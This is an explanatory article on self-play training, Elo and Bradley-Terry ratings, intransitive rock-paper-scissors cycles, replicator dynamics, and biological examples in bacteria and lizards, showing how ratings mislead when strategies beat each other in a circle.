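# Elo ratings and intransitive competition in self-play training

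## What are self-play, Elo ratings and intransitive competition?

Self-play trains a computer program at a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program needs no human teacher or library of expert games, and its opponent improves as it does. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give each player a single number for strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. People often use Elo to track a program's progress in self-play. Competition is intransitive when A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating per player cannot predict all three results, and a program that trains against its latest version may keep winning without improving. Intransitive cycles also occur in evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through populations.

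*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, through the 2019 systems OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, to language models that compete with themselves at word games. Robotics researchers also use self-play. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) taught simulated humanoid robots to dodge, lunge and dive by having them play tag.

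### Games, strategies and mixtures

In mathematics, a game consists of players, strategies and payoffs. Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, gave each player a finite set of "pure strategies" and assigned definite payments to every combination of choices. A strategy is a complete way of playing, which is a single throw in rock-paper-scissors but in chess would have to include a reply to every position that could arise. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. For example, each point in tennis is zero-sum if the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

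The payoff matrix is the table that gives the result of each strategy against each other one. For rock-paper-scissors it looks like this, with the payoff to the player who picks the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, each throw loses to one other, so an opponent can easily beat a player who always makes the same throw. The player can avoid this by choosing at random. A mixture, or "mixed strategy" in game theory, assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player makes a new draw from it every round.

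The only mixture of rock, paper and scissors that an opponent can't exploit is one third each. Suppose a player throws rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, and that a win scores 1 and a loss −1. An opponent who always throws paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so they average r − s per round. Always throwing rock averages s − p, and always throwing scissors averages p − r. These three averages add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can come out ahead by repeating that throw. They are all zero only when r, p and s are equal.

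That makes the equal mixture the game's Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. When both players mix equally, each averages zero, and a player who switches to anything else still averages zero. This is the only equilibrium, because if one player's mixture is lopsided, the opponent can win on average by picking the right throw, and the lopsided player could then do better by switching to equal thirds.

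The equilibrium strategy, an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, breaks even on average against any opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, paper would do better because it wins every round. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to the player who always throws rock, but a best response to one player can be a terrible choice against another.

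### From throws to trained agents

Researchers apply this framework to trained programs by treating each program as a single strategy. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) formally defines an agent as a neural network whose weights determine how it plays, and the game as a function that takes two agents and returns a number, positive if the first tends to win. One convenient choice is the probability that the first agent beats the second, minus one half. Each row and column of the payoff matrix then represents a whole agent, and the population is the set of agents that train against, or are compared with, one another.

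The entries of such a matrix have to be estimated by playing games. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) did this for agents trained to play simulated badminton, matching them against 30 saved opponents for 200 rallies each. Even with 200 rallies, Ding puts the margin of error at about seven percentage points either way when the two sides are closely matched.

### The self-play loop

In its simplest form, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call vanilla self-play, training goes as follows:

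1. Copy the current agent and freeze the copy, so that it stops learning.
2. Play a large number of games between the agent and the frozen copy.
3. Update the agent's weights so that the choices which led to wins become more likely.
4. Save a copy of the updated agent. This saved copy is a checkpoint.
5. Go back to the start, with the updated agent now supplying the opponent too.

Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Self-play is distinctive because the opponent is a copy of the agent. An agent learns little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent, or from beating a much weaker one. Balduzzi and colleagues give the mathematical reason for the second case. Once the chance of winning is close to one, a small change in the agent's weights barely changes that chance, so the learning signal almost disappears. A copy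 avoids both problems because it is always about as good as the agent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the result as a natural curriculum, with opponents matched in skill at every stage.

Self-play has many variations. Trainers often draw some opponents from older checkpoints, and some build leagues, which are populations of agents with different training roles. The robots that played tag faced a pool of up to 32 of their own earlier versions, with a new one added every 2,500 training rounds.

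### Why the win rate is no guide

When an agent learns a single-player video game, its rising score shows its progress. In self-play, the opponent improves in step with the agent, so the agent wins about half its games throughout training, however much it learns. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a help page for people who train agents in the Unity game engine, explains that total reward may not be a meaningful measure of learning because it depends entirely on how skilled the opponent is.

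Measuring agents against a fixed opponent soon stops being useful. In the game of tag, every later checkpoint beat the untrained pursuer in all of its games, and a perfect score against a novice doesn't distinguish a decent player from a superb one. Trainers want a scale that links the novice to the latest agent through all the versions in between, even when the two are too far apart for a direct match to be informative.

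### Elo's prediction formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised such a scale for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, the formula gives

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

If a game has no draws, the expected score is the probability of winning. Otherwise, a draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 0.6 could mean six wins and four losses in ten games, or two wins and eight draws.

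Only the gap between the ratings enters the formula. Three gaps give a feel for the scale:

| A's lead over B | 10^((b − a)/400) | A's expected score | Odds in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.750 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 points | 0.562 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 points | 0.100 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

The 400 in the formula sets the rating scale. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* states the rule as a 400-point lead making a player ten times as likely to win as to lose. Official chess uses a printed table that follows a slightly different curve. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists expected scores of 0.57 and 0.64 for leads of 50 and 100 points, as the formula does, but 0.92 instead of 0.91 for a lead of 400.

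Only the differences between Elo ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, a property *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls "shift agnostic", so the zero point has to be chosen. Hogg and colleagues gave the untrained robot a rating of 0, and their later checkpoints levelled off near 1,200. Each 400-point gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 1,200-point gap, taken literally, means the later checkpoints are favoured over the untrained robot by a thousand to one.

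A chess federation updates ratings as new results come in, taking points from players who score lower than predicted and giving them to players who score higher. A researcher with a set of saved checkpoints doesn't need to update ratings game by game.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

The alternative is to fit the ratings to all recorded results at once. This is called the Bradley-Terry fit, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each player a strength. If two players have strengths x and y, the model sets the first player's chance of winning at e^x / (e^x + e^y). Dividing top and bottom by e^x gives 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)), which is Elo's formula in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most probable.

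A 50-point lead raises an agent's expected score from 50% to about 57%. The margin of error after 200 rallies is also about seven percentage points, so 200 rallies between two badminton agents can hardly distinguish that lead from none. Fitting the ratings to thousands of rallies against a shared set of opponents can reduce this noise. An agent that never loses to another would get an infinite lead over it, so Hogg and colleagues added one imaginary drawn game to each pair.

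An Elo fit can leave out information about individual pairings because it has far fewer ratings than there are pairings. *Field-Time Transformers* (2026) reports a round robin, a tournament in which everyone plays everyone equally often, between 21 checkpoints of an agent for dark chess, a form of chess in which each player sees only part of the board. There are 210 pairings, but one checkpoint's rating is set at zero, so the fit has only 20 numbers to adjust. These can account for all 210 results only if the results are already highly ordered.

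### Transitive and intransitive

Elo ratings rely on transitivity. A set of strategies is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Otherwise it is intransitive (or "non-transitive"), and the simplest case is a cycle of three, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo's formula can't represent a cycle. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must be rated above B and B above C, which puts A above C even if C usually beats A.

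The formula can also fail when the players have a consistent order. If A has a 64% chance against B, and B has a 64% chance against C, each leads the next by 100 points, so A leads C by 200 and should score 76% against C. If A actually scores 52%, the three are still transitive in the sense that the better player wins more often, but no ratings reproduce all three results. Balduzzi and colleagues use a narrower definition of "transitive" that excludes this case, because it requires the result of every match, put on a suitable scale, to equal the difference between the two players' ratings.

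Self-play relies on the same assumption. Each round produces an agent that beats the previous one, and trainers hope that it also beats all the earlier ones. That hope can fail, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent always throws rock, the best response to its frozen copy is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new agent beats its predecessor in every game, but after three rounds training has returned to the agent it started with. The three new agents score 100%, 0% and 50% against the original rock player.

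Real agents are much more complex than a single throw, and one would expect a milder version of this in practice. Samvelyan warns that agents in self-play may forget how to play well against earlier versions of themselves. Ding's badminton agents mostly beat their predecessors, but the results table shows some exceptions. Ding takes these as a sign of possible intransitivity, in which a policy that is strong against recent opponents remains vulnerable to an older style. A rating averages over such exceptions. The tag-playing robots' ratings levelled off at about 1,200 after about 5,000 rounds of training, yet much later checkpoints still found new ways to beat old opponents. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the pursuer and the evader taking turns gaining the advantage. However, they had only one training run, and the rating curve alone would look just as flat if the robots had stopped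 learning.

When an agent trained by self-play gets "better", we need to say which opponents it is better against. In a transitive game this doesn't matter, because the answer is the same for every opponent. In an intransitive game, whether training has achieved anything can depend on the choice of opponent. The question is therefore when an agent can beat its last version without being better overall.

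## What does evolutionary game theory predict when strategies beat each other in a circle?

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock and always switches to the best response against its last opponent returns to rock in three rounds. Evolutionary game theory describes a more gradual change. It predicts how the mix of strategies in a large population shifts as the more successful ones spread.

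### The replicator equation

The standard model is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. Christopher Zeeman spelled out its assumptions in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*. Members of a large population meet at random. Each plays one fixed strategy, which its offspring inherit, and individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that births aren't essential, because strategies can also spread by learning, copying or infection.

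A strategy's share is the fraction of the population that plays it. Suppose the players of strategy i multiply at the rate c + f_i, where f_i is their average payoff against the current population and c is a background growth rate common to everyone. The whole population then grows at the rate c + f̄, where f̄ is the average payoff of all its members. A fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom, so the background rate cancels, and the share x_i obeys

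dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A strategy's share grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. A strategy that does badly can still spread if the others do worse. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero because no one is using it for others to copy.

Here is the equation at work in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, for a population with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

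| Strategy | Share | Payoff against this population | Change in share per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

The average payoff is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, so each strategy's growth rate equals its payoff. Rock shrinks at a rate of 0.1, paper grows at 0.3 and scissors shrinks at 0.2.

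The population's average payoff stays at zero because the payoffs in a zero-sum game cancel, whatever share of the population each strategy has. It would stay at zero even if a new strategy beat all three and wiped them out, so it can't measure progress any more than an agent's 50% win rate against its own copy can.

### Why the shares go round in a loop

Paper's share of the population grows as long as rock is more common than scissors. This growth reduces rock's share, and once rock is rarer than scissors, paper starts to shrink too. By then scissors is spreading, and rock will spread next.

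The shares of rock, paper and scissors return exactly to where they started because their product never changes. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If r, p and s are the shares, that sum is (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0. The product therefore stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Its largest possible value is 1/27, or about 0.037, which it reaches only when the shares are equal. The mixtures with a product of 0.03 form a closed loop around the point of equal shares, and the population keeps travelling round it, with each share swinging between about 18% and 52%. A population that starts further from equal shares follows a wider loop.

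The population's average over time is the equal mixture, although the population itself never reaches it. Paper's share ends each cycle where it began, so its growth rate must average zero over the cycle. That growth rate is r − s, so rock and scissors have the same average share. Rock's growth rate, s − p, must also average zero, so scissors and paper have the same average share. Each strategy therefore averages one third, which is its share in the game's Nash equilibrium.

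With more than three strategies, the path need not be a simple loop. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. If no such equilibrium exists, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment* (2019) adds that the same reasoning applies to the smaller game that remains. A population can therefore make progress by losing those strategies and still cycle among the rest.

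### When a win is worth more or less than a loss costs

Now let a win pay a and a loss pay −b, with nothing for a tie. The payoffs of the three strategies add up to a − b. The population average is (a − b)(rp + ps + sr), because each meeting between two different strategies gives the pair a − b in total. The product of the shares therefore grows at the rate

(a − b) × (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)).

The second factor equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares, so it is positive unless all three are equal. The direction depends only on a and b:

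- If a exceeds b, the product rises to its maximum and the population spirals in to the equal mixture.
- If a equals b, the population circles for ever.
- If b exceeds a, the product falls towards zero and the population swings ever closer to the edges, where at least one strategy is missing.

For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second factor is 0.07. The product therefore grows at 7% per unit of time when a = 2 and b = 1, and shrinks at the same rate when a = 1 and b = 2.

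Hofbauer and Sigmund credit the general theorem to Zeeman (1980). Zeeman's method also relies on a product of shares that rises along every path to a stable mixture. When the three wins and three losses all have different sizes, *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives the test, which compares the product of the three winning payoffs with the product of the sizes of the three losses.

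Hofbauer and Sigmund plot an outward spiral for a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win scores 0.55 and a loss scores −1. The population stays near all-rock, then shifts to nearly all-paper, then to nearly all-scissors, staying longer each time. Someone who observed it only during one of these stays would wrongly conclude that a single strategy had won. Even the average of each strategy's share over time may never settle.

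Games in self-play are usually zero-sum, which puts them on the border between spiralling in and spiralling out. Zeeman calls a game stable if small changes to its payoff matrix don't change the overall pattern of movement, and zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is not stable in this sense. A real population would therefore probably drift inward or outward because of details that the simple model leaves out.

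Some of those details act as an extra payoff. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) analyses the effect of such a payoff on zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. The population moves inwards, towards the equal mixture, if the extra payoff favours strategies with shares below one third, and outwards if it favours those above. A penalty for being common therefore pulls the population inwards, but payoffs that depend on the population in more complicated ways can create a lasting cycle of their own.

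### Jumps, chance, newcomers and neighbours

In the replicator equation, shares change smoothly. If the example population instead moves forward one full unit of time in a single step, its shares become 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, and their product falls from 0.030 to 0.028. The product always falls in the zero-sum game because the three growth factors, here 0.9, 1.3 and 0.8, add up to 3, and positive numbers that add up to 3 have a product of at most 1. A population that changes in steps therefore spirals outwards, faster when the steps are larger.

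Chance also pushes the population outward. If each generation is a random draw of N members from the one before, the expected product of the three strategies' shares falls by about 3/N per generation, or 3% for a population of 100 and 0.03% for a population of 10,000. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) finds the same outward drift in a model where one individual at a time reproduces and another dies. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, there is also an inward pull, and above a critical population size it is stronger than the drift on average.

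Once a strategy dies out by chance, the cycle ends, and the strategy it would have beaten always eliminates the other. If scissors disappears, for example, nothing beats paper, so paper eliminates rock.

Mutation works against these losses. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a small constant inflow ε of every strategy to the replicator equation. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, this adds ε(1/r + 1/p + 1/s − 9) to the growth rate of the product of the three shares. The term is positive unless the shares are equal, so any inflow, however small, makes the population spiral in toward equal shares instead of cycling forever. If a win adds a to a strategy's payoff and a loss subtracts a larger amount b, an inflow below (b − a)/18 is too weak to hold the population at equal shares. It still prevents any strategy from dying out, because the mutation term grows without limit as any share approaches zero, and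 the population ends up cycling at some distance from the edges.

These predictions assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If individuals mostly meet their neighbours, different strategies can be on the rise in different places at the same time. Earlier work had established that cyclic competition lets all the species coexist when individuals stay put. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) finds that movement can also endanger this coexistence.

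### Bacteria in flasks and on plates

Biologists at Stanford and Yale tested the effect of mixing in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin called colicin and is immune to it, another is sensitive to the toxin, and the third is resistant but doesn't make it. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows growth further. In liquid culture, the resistant strain grew about 1.9 times as fast as the producer and 0.6 times as fast as the sensitive strain.

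The team grew the three strains together in three environments for about a week, or 66 bacterial generations, with three replicates of each:

| Environment | Daily transfer to fresh food | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Still plates | Press the plate onto velvet and the velvet onto a new plate, keeping the pattern of patches | All three strains stayed abundant |
| Shaken flasks | Move a small sample of the mixed liquid | Only the resistant strain stayed detectable |
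| Mixed plates | Press the plate onto the velvet several times at different angles | Much the same as the flasks |

The mixed plates rule out the explanation that bacteria behave differently in liquid. Photographs of the still plates show patches of the resistant strain advancing on the producer and the producer advancing on the sensitive strain. In the team's computer simulation of the mixed case, the producer wiped out the sensitive strain and then lost to the resistant one. This fits the rule about survivors, since the sensitive strain is the one that outgrows the resistant strain.

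The competition itself must have caused the losses, because a flask of this kind holds billions of bacteria, too many for chance to explain them. The team stopped the experiment after only a week because new resistant mutants were arising from the sensitive strain, so it gives no evidence that the three strains would coexist on still plates indefinitely. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, still treats the experiment as a standard example. It explains that rare toxin producers in a mixed culture share the benefit of killing with the other strains, while on a surface they get the cleared space to themselves.

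In circular competition, a stronger attack also may not help the attacker. Suppose the stake in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors doubles whenever rock meets scissors. The equilibrium then shifts from equal thirds to one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Rock's extra strength reduces the share of scissors, which benefits paper. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (2020) reports that the weakest of three engineered *E. coli* strains survived when each strain produced a toxin that killed the next.

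### Lizards on a sandstone outcrop

*An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) opens with the best-known case from the wild, the side-blotched lizards of California. Males with orange throats are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue-throated males defend smaller territories. Yellow-throated males hold no territory, but they resemble females and sneak matings in other males' territories. Orange does well against blue, yellow against orange, and blue against yellow.

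Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed the lizards on one 250-metre outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked every adult, mapped home ranges, and counted how many females each male had to himself and how many he shared. From 1991 on they tracked between 62 and 127 males a year. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The counts of females fit this order, because males of each colour had access to more females when they had more neighbours of the colour that came before theirs. In 1993, an orange male had sole access to 1.10 more females for each blue neighbour. In 1992, a yellow male had sole access to 0.23 more females and shared 0.54 more for each orange neighbour. A blue male shared 0.25 more females for each yellow neighbour.

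This is good evidence that the three types beat each other in a circle, but a single turn can't distinguish an endless loop from a slow spiral. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, had a longer record, from 1990 to 2013, and three more outcrops stocked with laboratory-bred lizards. They fitted the replicator equation to the yearly frequencies of the colours. The fit showed the circle, but each colour also did worst when it was itself common, which pulls the mix towards a steady balance. If weather and density were constant, the population would settle at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years, even from a very lopsided start. Friedman and colleagues argue that the real population keeps swinging every four to five years because hot and cool summers change the payoffs, which shifts the balance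 point.

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found two gene variants instead of the three these models assumed. Orange males carry two copies of one variant. Nearly all blue males and most yellow ones carry at least one copy of the other, and a male with that variant probably turns yellow if he fails to win a territory. Sons therefore don't simply inherit their fathers' strategy, although the replicator equation assumes they do. This casts some doubt on the payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated, but not on the swings in the field counts.

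Corl and colleagues also simulated how long the variety lasts in populations of 100 lizards. The old model, with three inherited colours, lost a gene variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs. A model with two variants, in which a fixed 40% of males carrying the blue variant turned yellow, did so in 3% of runs. When one variant produces two strategies, a strategy lost by chance for a generation can reappear.

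A new strategy can also end a circle. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller and colleagues, 2026) describes European wall lizards whose three colour types had coexisted for about a million years until a new white-throated type spread and upset the balance. The theory's predictions hold for a fixed set of strategies and don't cover whether a better one will appear.

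### Predictions that a trainer could check

If agents in self-play beat each other in a circle, and training spreads successful strategies roughly as the replicator equation describes, a trainer should find four things. Learning rules such as fictitious play and gradient self-play may not behave this way.

1. Old strategies come back. Some late checkpoints should play much like far earlier ones and lose to versions that training had long left behind. Their results against a fixed set of old opponents should rise and fall instead of climbing.
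2. The average payoff within the population stays constant, as it would during steady improvement too.
3. Small, well-mixed populations lose strategies. Halving the population should roughly double the pace at which chance removes variety, and splitting it into groups that mostly play among themselves should slow the losses.
4. Averages over time are more stable than the current state. Against shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.3 per round, but against the average of a full lap the same opponent only breaks even. A random pick from a full circle of checkpoints should therefore be harder to exploit than the latest one, unless the population is spiralling outwards, in which case the average may not settle either.

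## What does an Elo rating record when strategies beat each other in a circle?

An Elo rating records how well an agent scored, on average, against the opponents it played. If Elo's formula fits the agents, the choice of opponents doesn't affect the ratings in the long run. But when agents beat each other in a circle, the same twelve agents can have ratings that climb by 1,600 points, stay level or fall, depending only on who plays whom.

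### The update rule

After each game, Elo's system moves points from one player to the other. If A's expected score was E and A's actual score was S (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), then

A's new rating = A's old rating + K(S − E),

and B loses whatever A gains. K is a constant, typically 16 or 32. Suppose that K is 32 and A is 100 points ahead, so E is 0.64. A win gives A 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points, and a loss costs 20.5. If A really does win 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average.

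Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that this rule is a form of gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a prediction was, and it repeatedly nudges the adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the adjustable numbers are the ratings, and the loss is

−S ln E − (1 − S) ln(1 − E).

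For a player with a 64% expected score, the log loss is 0.45 after a win and 1.02 after a defeat, because the formula penalises less likely results more. The slope of this loss with respect to E is (E − S)/(E(1 − E)), and E rises with A's rating at a rate proportional to E(1 − E). Multiplying the two cancels E(1 − E), so the slope with respect to the rating is E − S times a constant. A step downhill therefore changes the rating in proportion to S − E, which is Elo's rule, with K setting the size of the step.

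The Elo procedure fits the ratings that best predict the results of the games it is given. It does not test whether the players have a consistent order.

### Where the ratings come to rest

The ratings stop drifting when the expected change is zero for every player, which means that each player's predicted total score equals their actual total score. In a round robin, as Balduzzi and colleagues put it, the tables of predicted and actual results must have the same row sums. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses the same condition for the Bradley-Terry fit.

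In rock-paper-scissors, each throw beats one throw and loses to another, for a total score of 1. Equal ratings predict the same total, ½ + ½, so all three throws get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every pairing, although every result is certain. Three players who each win half their games against each of the others would also get equal ratings, so the ratings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

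In a round robin, the ratings always put the players in order of their total scores. Tang, Wang and Jin (*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, 2025) prove this. If each player also plays an imaginary even game against themselves, every player's predicted total is the same increasing function of their rating, so a higher total requires a higher rating.

More games make Elo's predicted totals more accurate but don't help it predict individual pairings. Rowland and colleagues calculate that, for twelve agents, about 2,300 games per pairing guarantee that every predicted total is within half a point of its true value, with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious, and fewer games would often be enough. However, even after a million games of rock against paper, Elo's prediction would still be 50%.

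### Splitting a table into ratings and cycles

To see what the ratings leave out, convert each win rate p into the rating lead that would produce it:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The lead is the log-odds of winning, expressed in Elo points. A 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and a 90% win rate to 382. L(i, j) is the lead implied by i's results against j, so L(j, i) = −L(i, j).

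If Elo's formula fits, L(i, j) is just i's rating minus j's rating. Going round any three players, the leads then cancel:

L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum above is zero for every three players, there are ratings that reproduce the whole table. We can rate each player by the average of their leads over everyone, counting zero against themselves. The lead between two players minus the difference between their ratings then equals the average of the sum above over every possible third player, which is zero.

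Any table of pairwise leads splits into a rating part and a cyclic part. The rating part consists of the differences between the players' average leads, and no single rating per player can reproduce the cyclic part. With twelve players, the table has 66 independent numbers, one per pairing. The rating part accounts for 11 of them and the cyclic part for the other 55.

A cycle of three always fails the test, because all three leads round the circle are positive and can't add up to zero. A transitive table can fail it too. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, use an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time:

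| Pairing | Win rate of the first | Lead it implies | Rating part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 35 | 146 | −111 |
| B against C | 52% | 14 | 125 | −111 |
| A against C | 90% | 382 | 271 | +111 |

A, B and C have a consistent order, but no ratings fit their results exactly, because the rating differences around the trio sum to 35 + 14 − 382 = −333 instead of zero. The cyclic component gives B 111 points against A, C 111 points against B, and A 111 points against C, which isn't enough to reverse any result.

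Elo's ratings for a round robin between these three differ slightly from the split's, because Elo matches total scores and the split averages the leads. Elo puts A 122 points above B and B 99 points above C. That order is right, but all three predictions are off by 12 percentage points. Elo predicts that A beats B 67% of the time instead of 55%, B beats C 64% instead of 52%, and A beats C 78% instead of 90%.

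Elo can also rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes transitive games in which one player narrowly beats everyone and another beats the weakest by a wide margin. Suppose the first player beats each of the other two 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. In a round robin, the first player has 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 expected wins and the second has 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35. Elo therefore rates the second player about 63 points higher and predicts that it will beat the first 59% of the time, when it actually does so 45% of the time.

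Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rating. The second player has the better average result in this group, but the first is the better choice for someone who wants the player most likely to win any given match.

### Twelve checkpoints, two schedules

Now suppose a training run saves twelve checkpoints whose strategies repeat every three, so checkpoint 4 plays like checkpoint 1 and checkpoint 5 like checkpoint 2. Each checkpoint beats the one before it 70% of the time, and checkpoints with the same strategy split their games evenly. Because checkpoint 1 plays like checkpoint 4, it also beats checkpoint 3 70% of the time.

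Suppose first that only consecutive checkpoints play each other. Each wins 70% of its games against its predecessor, which implies a rating lead of about 147 points. Checkpoint 12 uses the same strategy as checkpoint 3, so it would lose 70% of its games against checkpoint 1. But after eleven steps its rating is 1,619 points higher than checkpoint 1's, which implies odds of about 11,000 to 1 in its favour.

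The recorded games can't show whether the agent was improving. There are eleven pairings and eleven rating gaps to adjust, so the ratings can reproduce any set of win rates between neighbours exactly. Their predictions can be wrong only for pairings that were never played.

In a full round robin, each checkpoint plays eleven opponents:

| Opponents | Number | Score against them |
|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | 3 | 1.5 |
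| The strategy it beats | 4 | 2.8 |
| The strategy that beats it | 4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 11 | 5.5 |

Every checkpoint scores 5.5 out of 11, so all twelve get the same rating. This is fairer, since the run made no progress, but the equal ratings don't show that the checkpoints beat each other in a circle. Elo predicts a score of 50% in all 66 pairings and is wrong by 20 percentage points in 48 of them.

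A schedule between these extremes can even make the ratings fall. Suppose each checkpoint plays the two before it, beating the more recent one 70% of the time and losing to the older one 70% of the time. The wins raise the newer checkpoints' ratings and the losses lower them. There are about as many pairings of each kind, but the losses outweigh the wins because a gap of two steps spans more of the rating curve. Solving the row sums puts the last checkpoint about 230 points below the first.

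### The resting point depends on who plays whom

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove that this dependence is general in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*. They assume that each pair's win rates and its chance of being the next to play are fixed.

Elo can still give definite ratings when strategies beat each other in a circle. The ratings have exactly one resting point, up to adding a constant to every player's rating, as long as the schedule connects all the players through some chain of opponents. If it doesn't, the separate groups have no common scale.

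If the table fails the trio test, different schedules give different ratings. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, such as games between neighbours, so that only one route of opponents links any two players. The rating gap between two players is then the sum of the leads along their route. If the table fails the test, some pair of players has two possible routes with different sums, and building a schedule around each route gives that pair two different rating gaps.

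This affects transitive players too. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which player 2 does at least as well as player 3 against everyone, and beats player 3 in 60% of their games. The schedule contains only the pairings 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, which implies a lead of nearly 800 points. The schedule compares player 2 with player 5 only through player 4, with leads of 147 and 7 points. So Elo puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, and playing more games on this schedule would not correct the error.

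On average, the ratings move towards the resting point. Ratings updated after every game keep fluctuating around it, and Hamilton and colleagues leave open whether these fluctuations settle into a stable pattern. The resting point can also move if the schedule changes, as when a system pairs players with similar ratings.

Hamilton and colleagues also propose a score that compares the cyclic component with the rating part. They measure the size of each part of the table as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which are in natural logarithms. The score is one plus the size of the cyclic component, divided by one plus the size of the rating part, so it is above 1 when the cyclic component is larger. The transitive trio with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90% scores about 0.7, and the twelve checkpoints score 9.3, because their rating part is zero. The score requires an estimate of every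 pairing, so a trainer who has only played neighbours against each other can't compute it.

### Copies of a beaten agent

Even in a round robin, Elo ratings can depend on which agents are entered. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three get the same rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. Fitting Elo ratings to each agent's total score now puts B 72 points above the average and A 72 points below (the paper prints 63). With this 144-point gap, Elo predicts that B will win about 70% of its games against A, but B wins only 10%.

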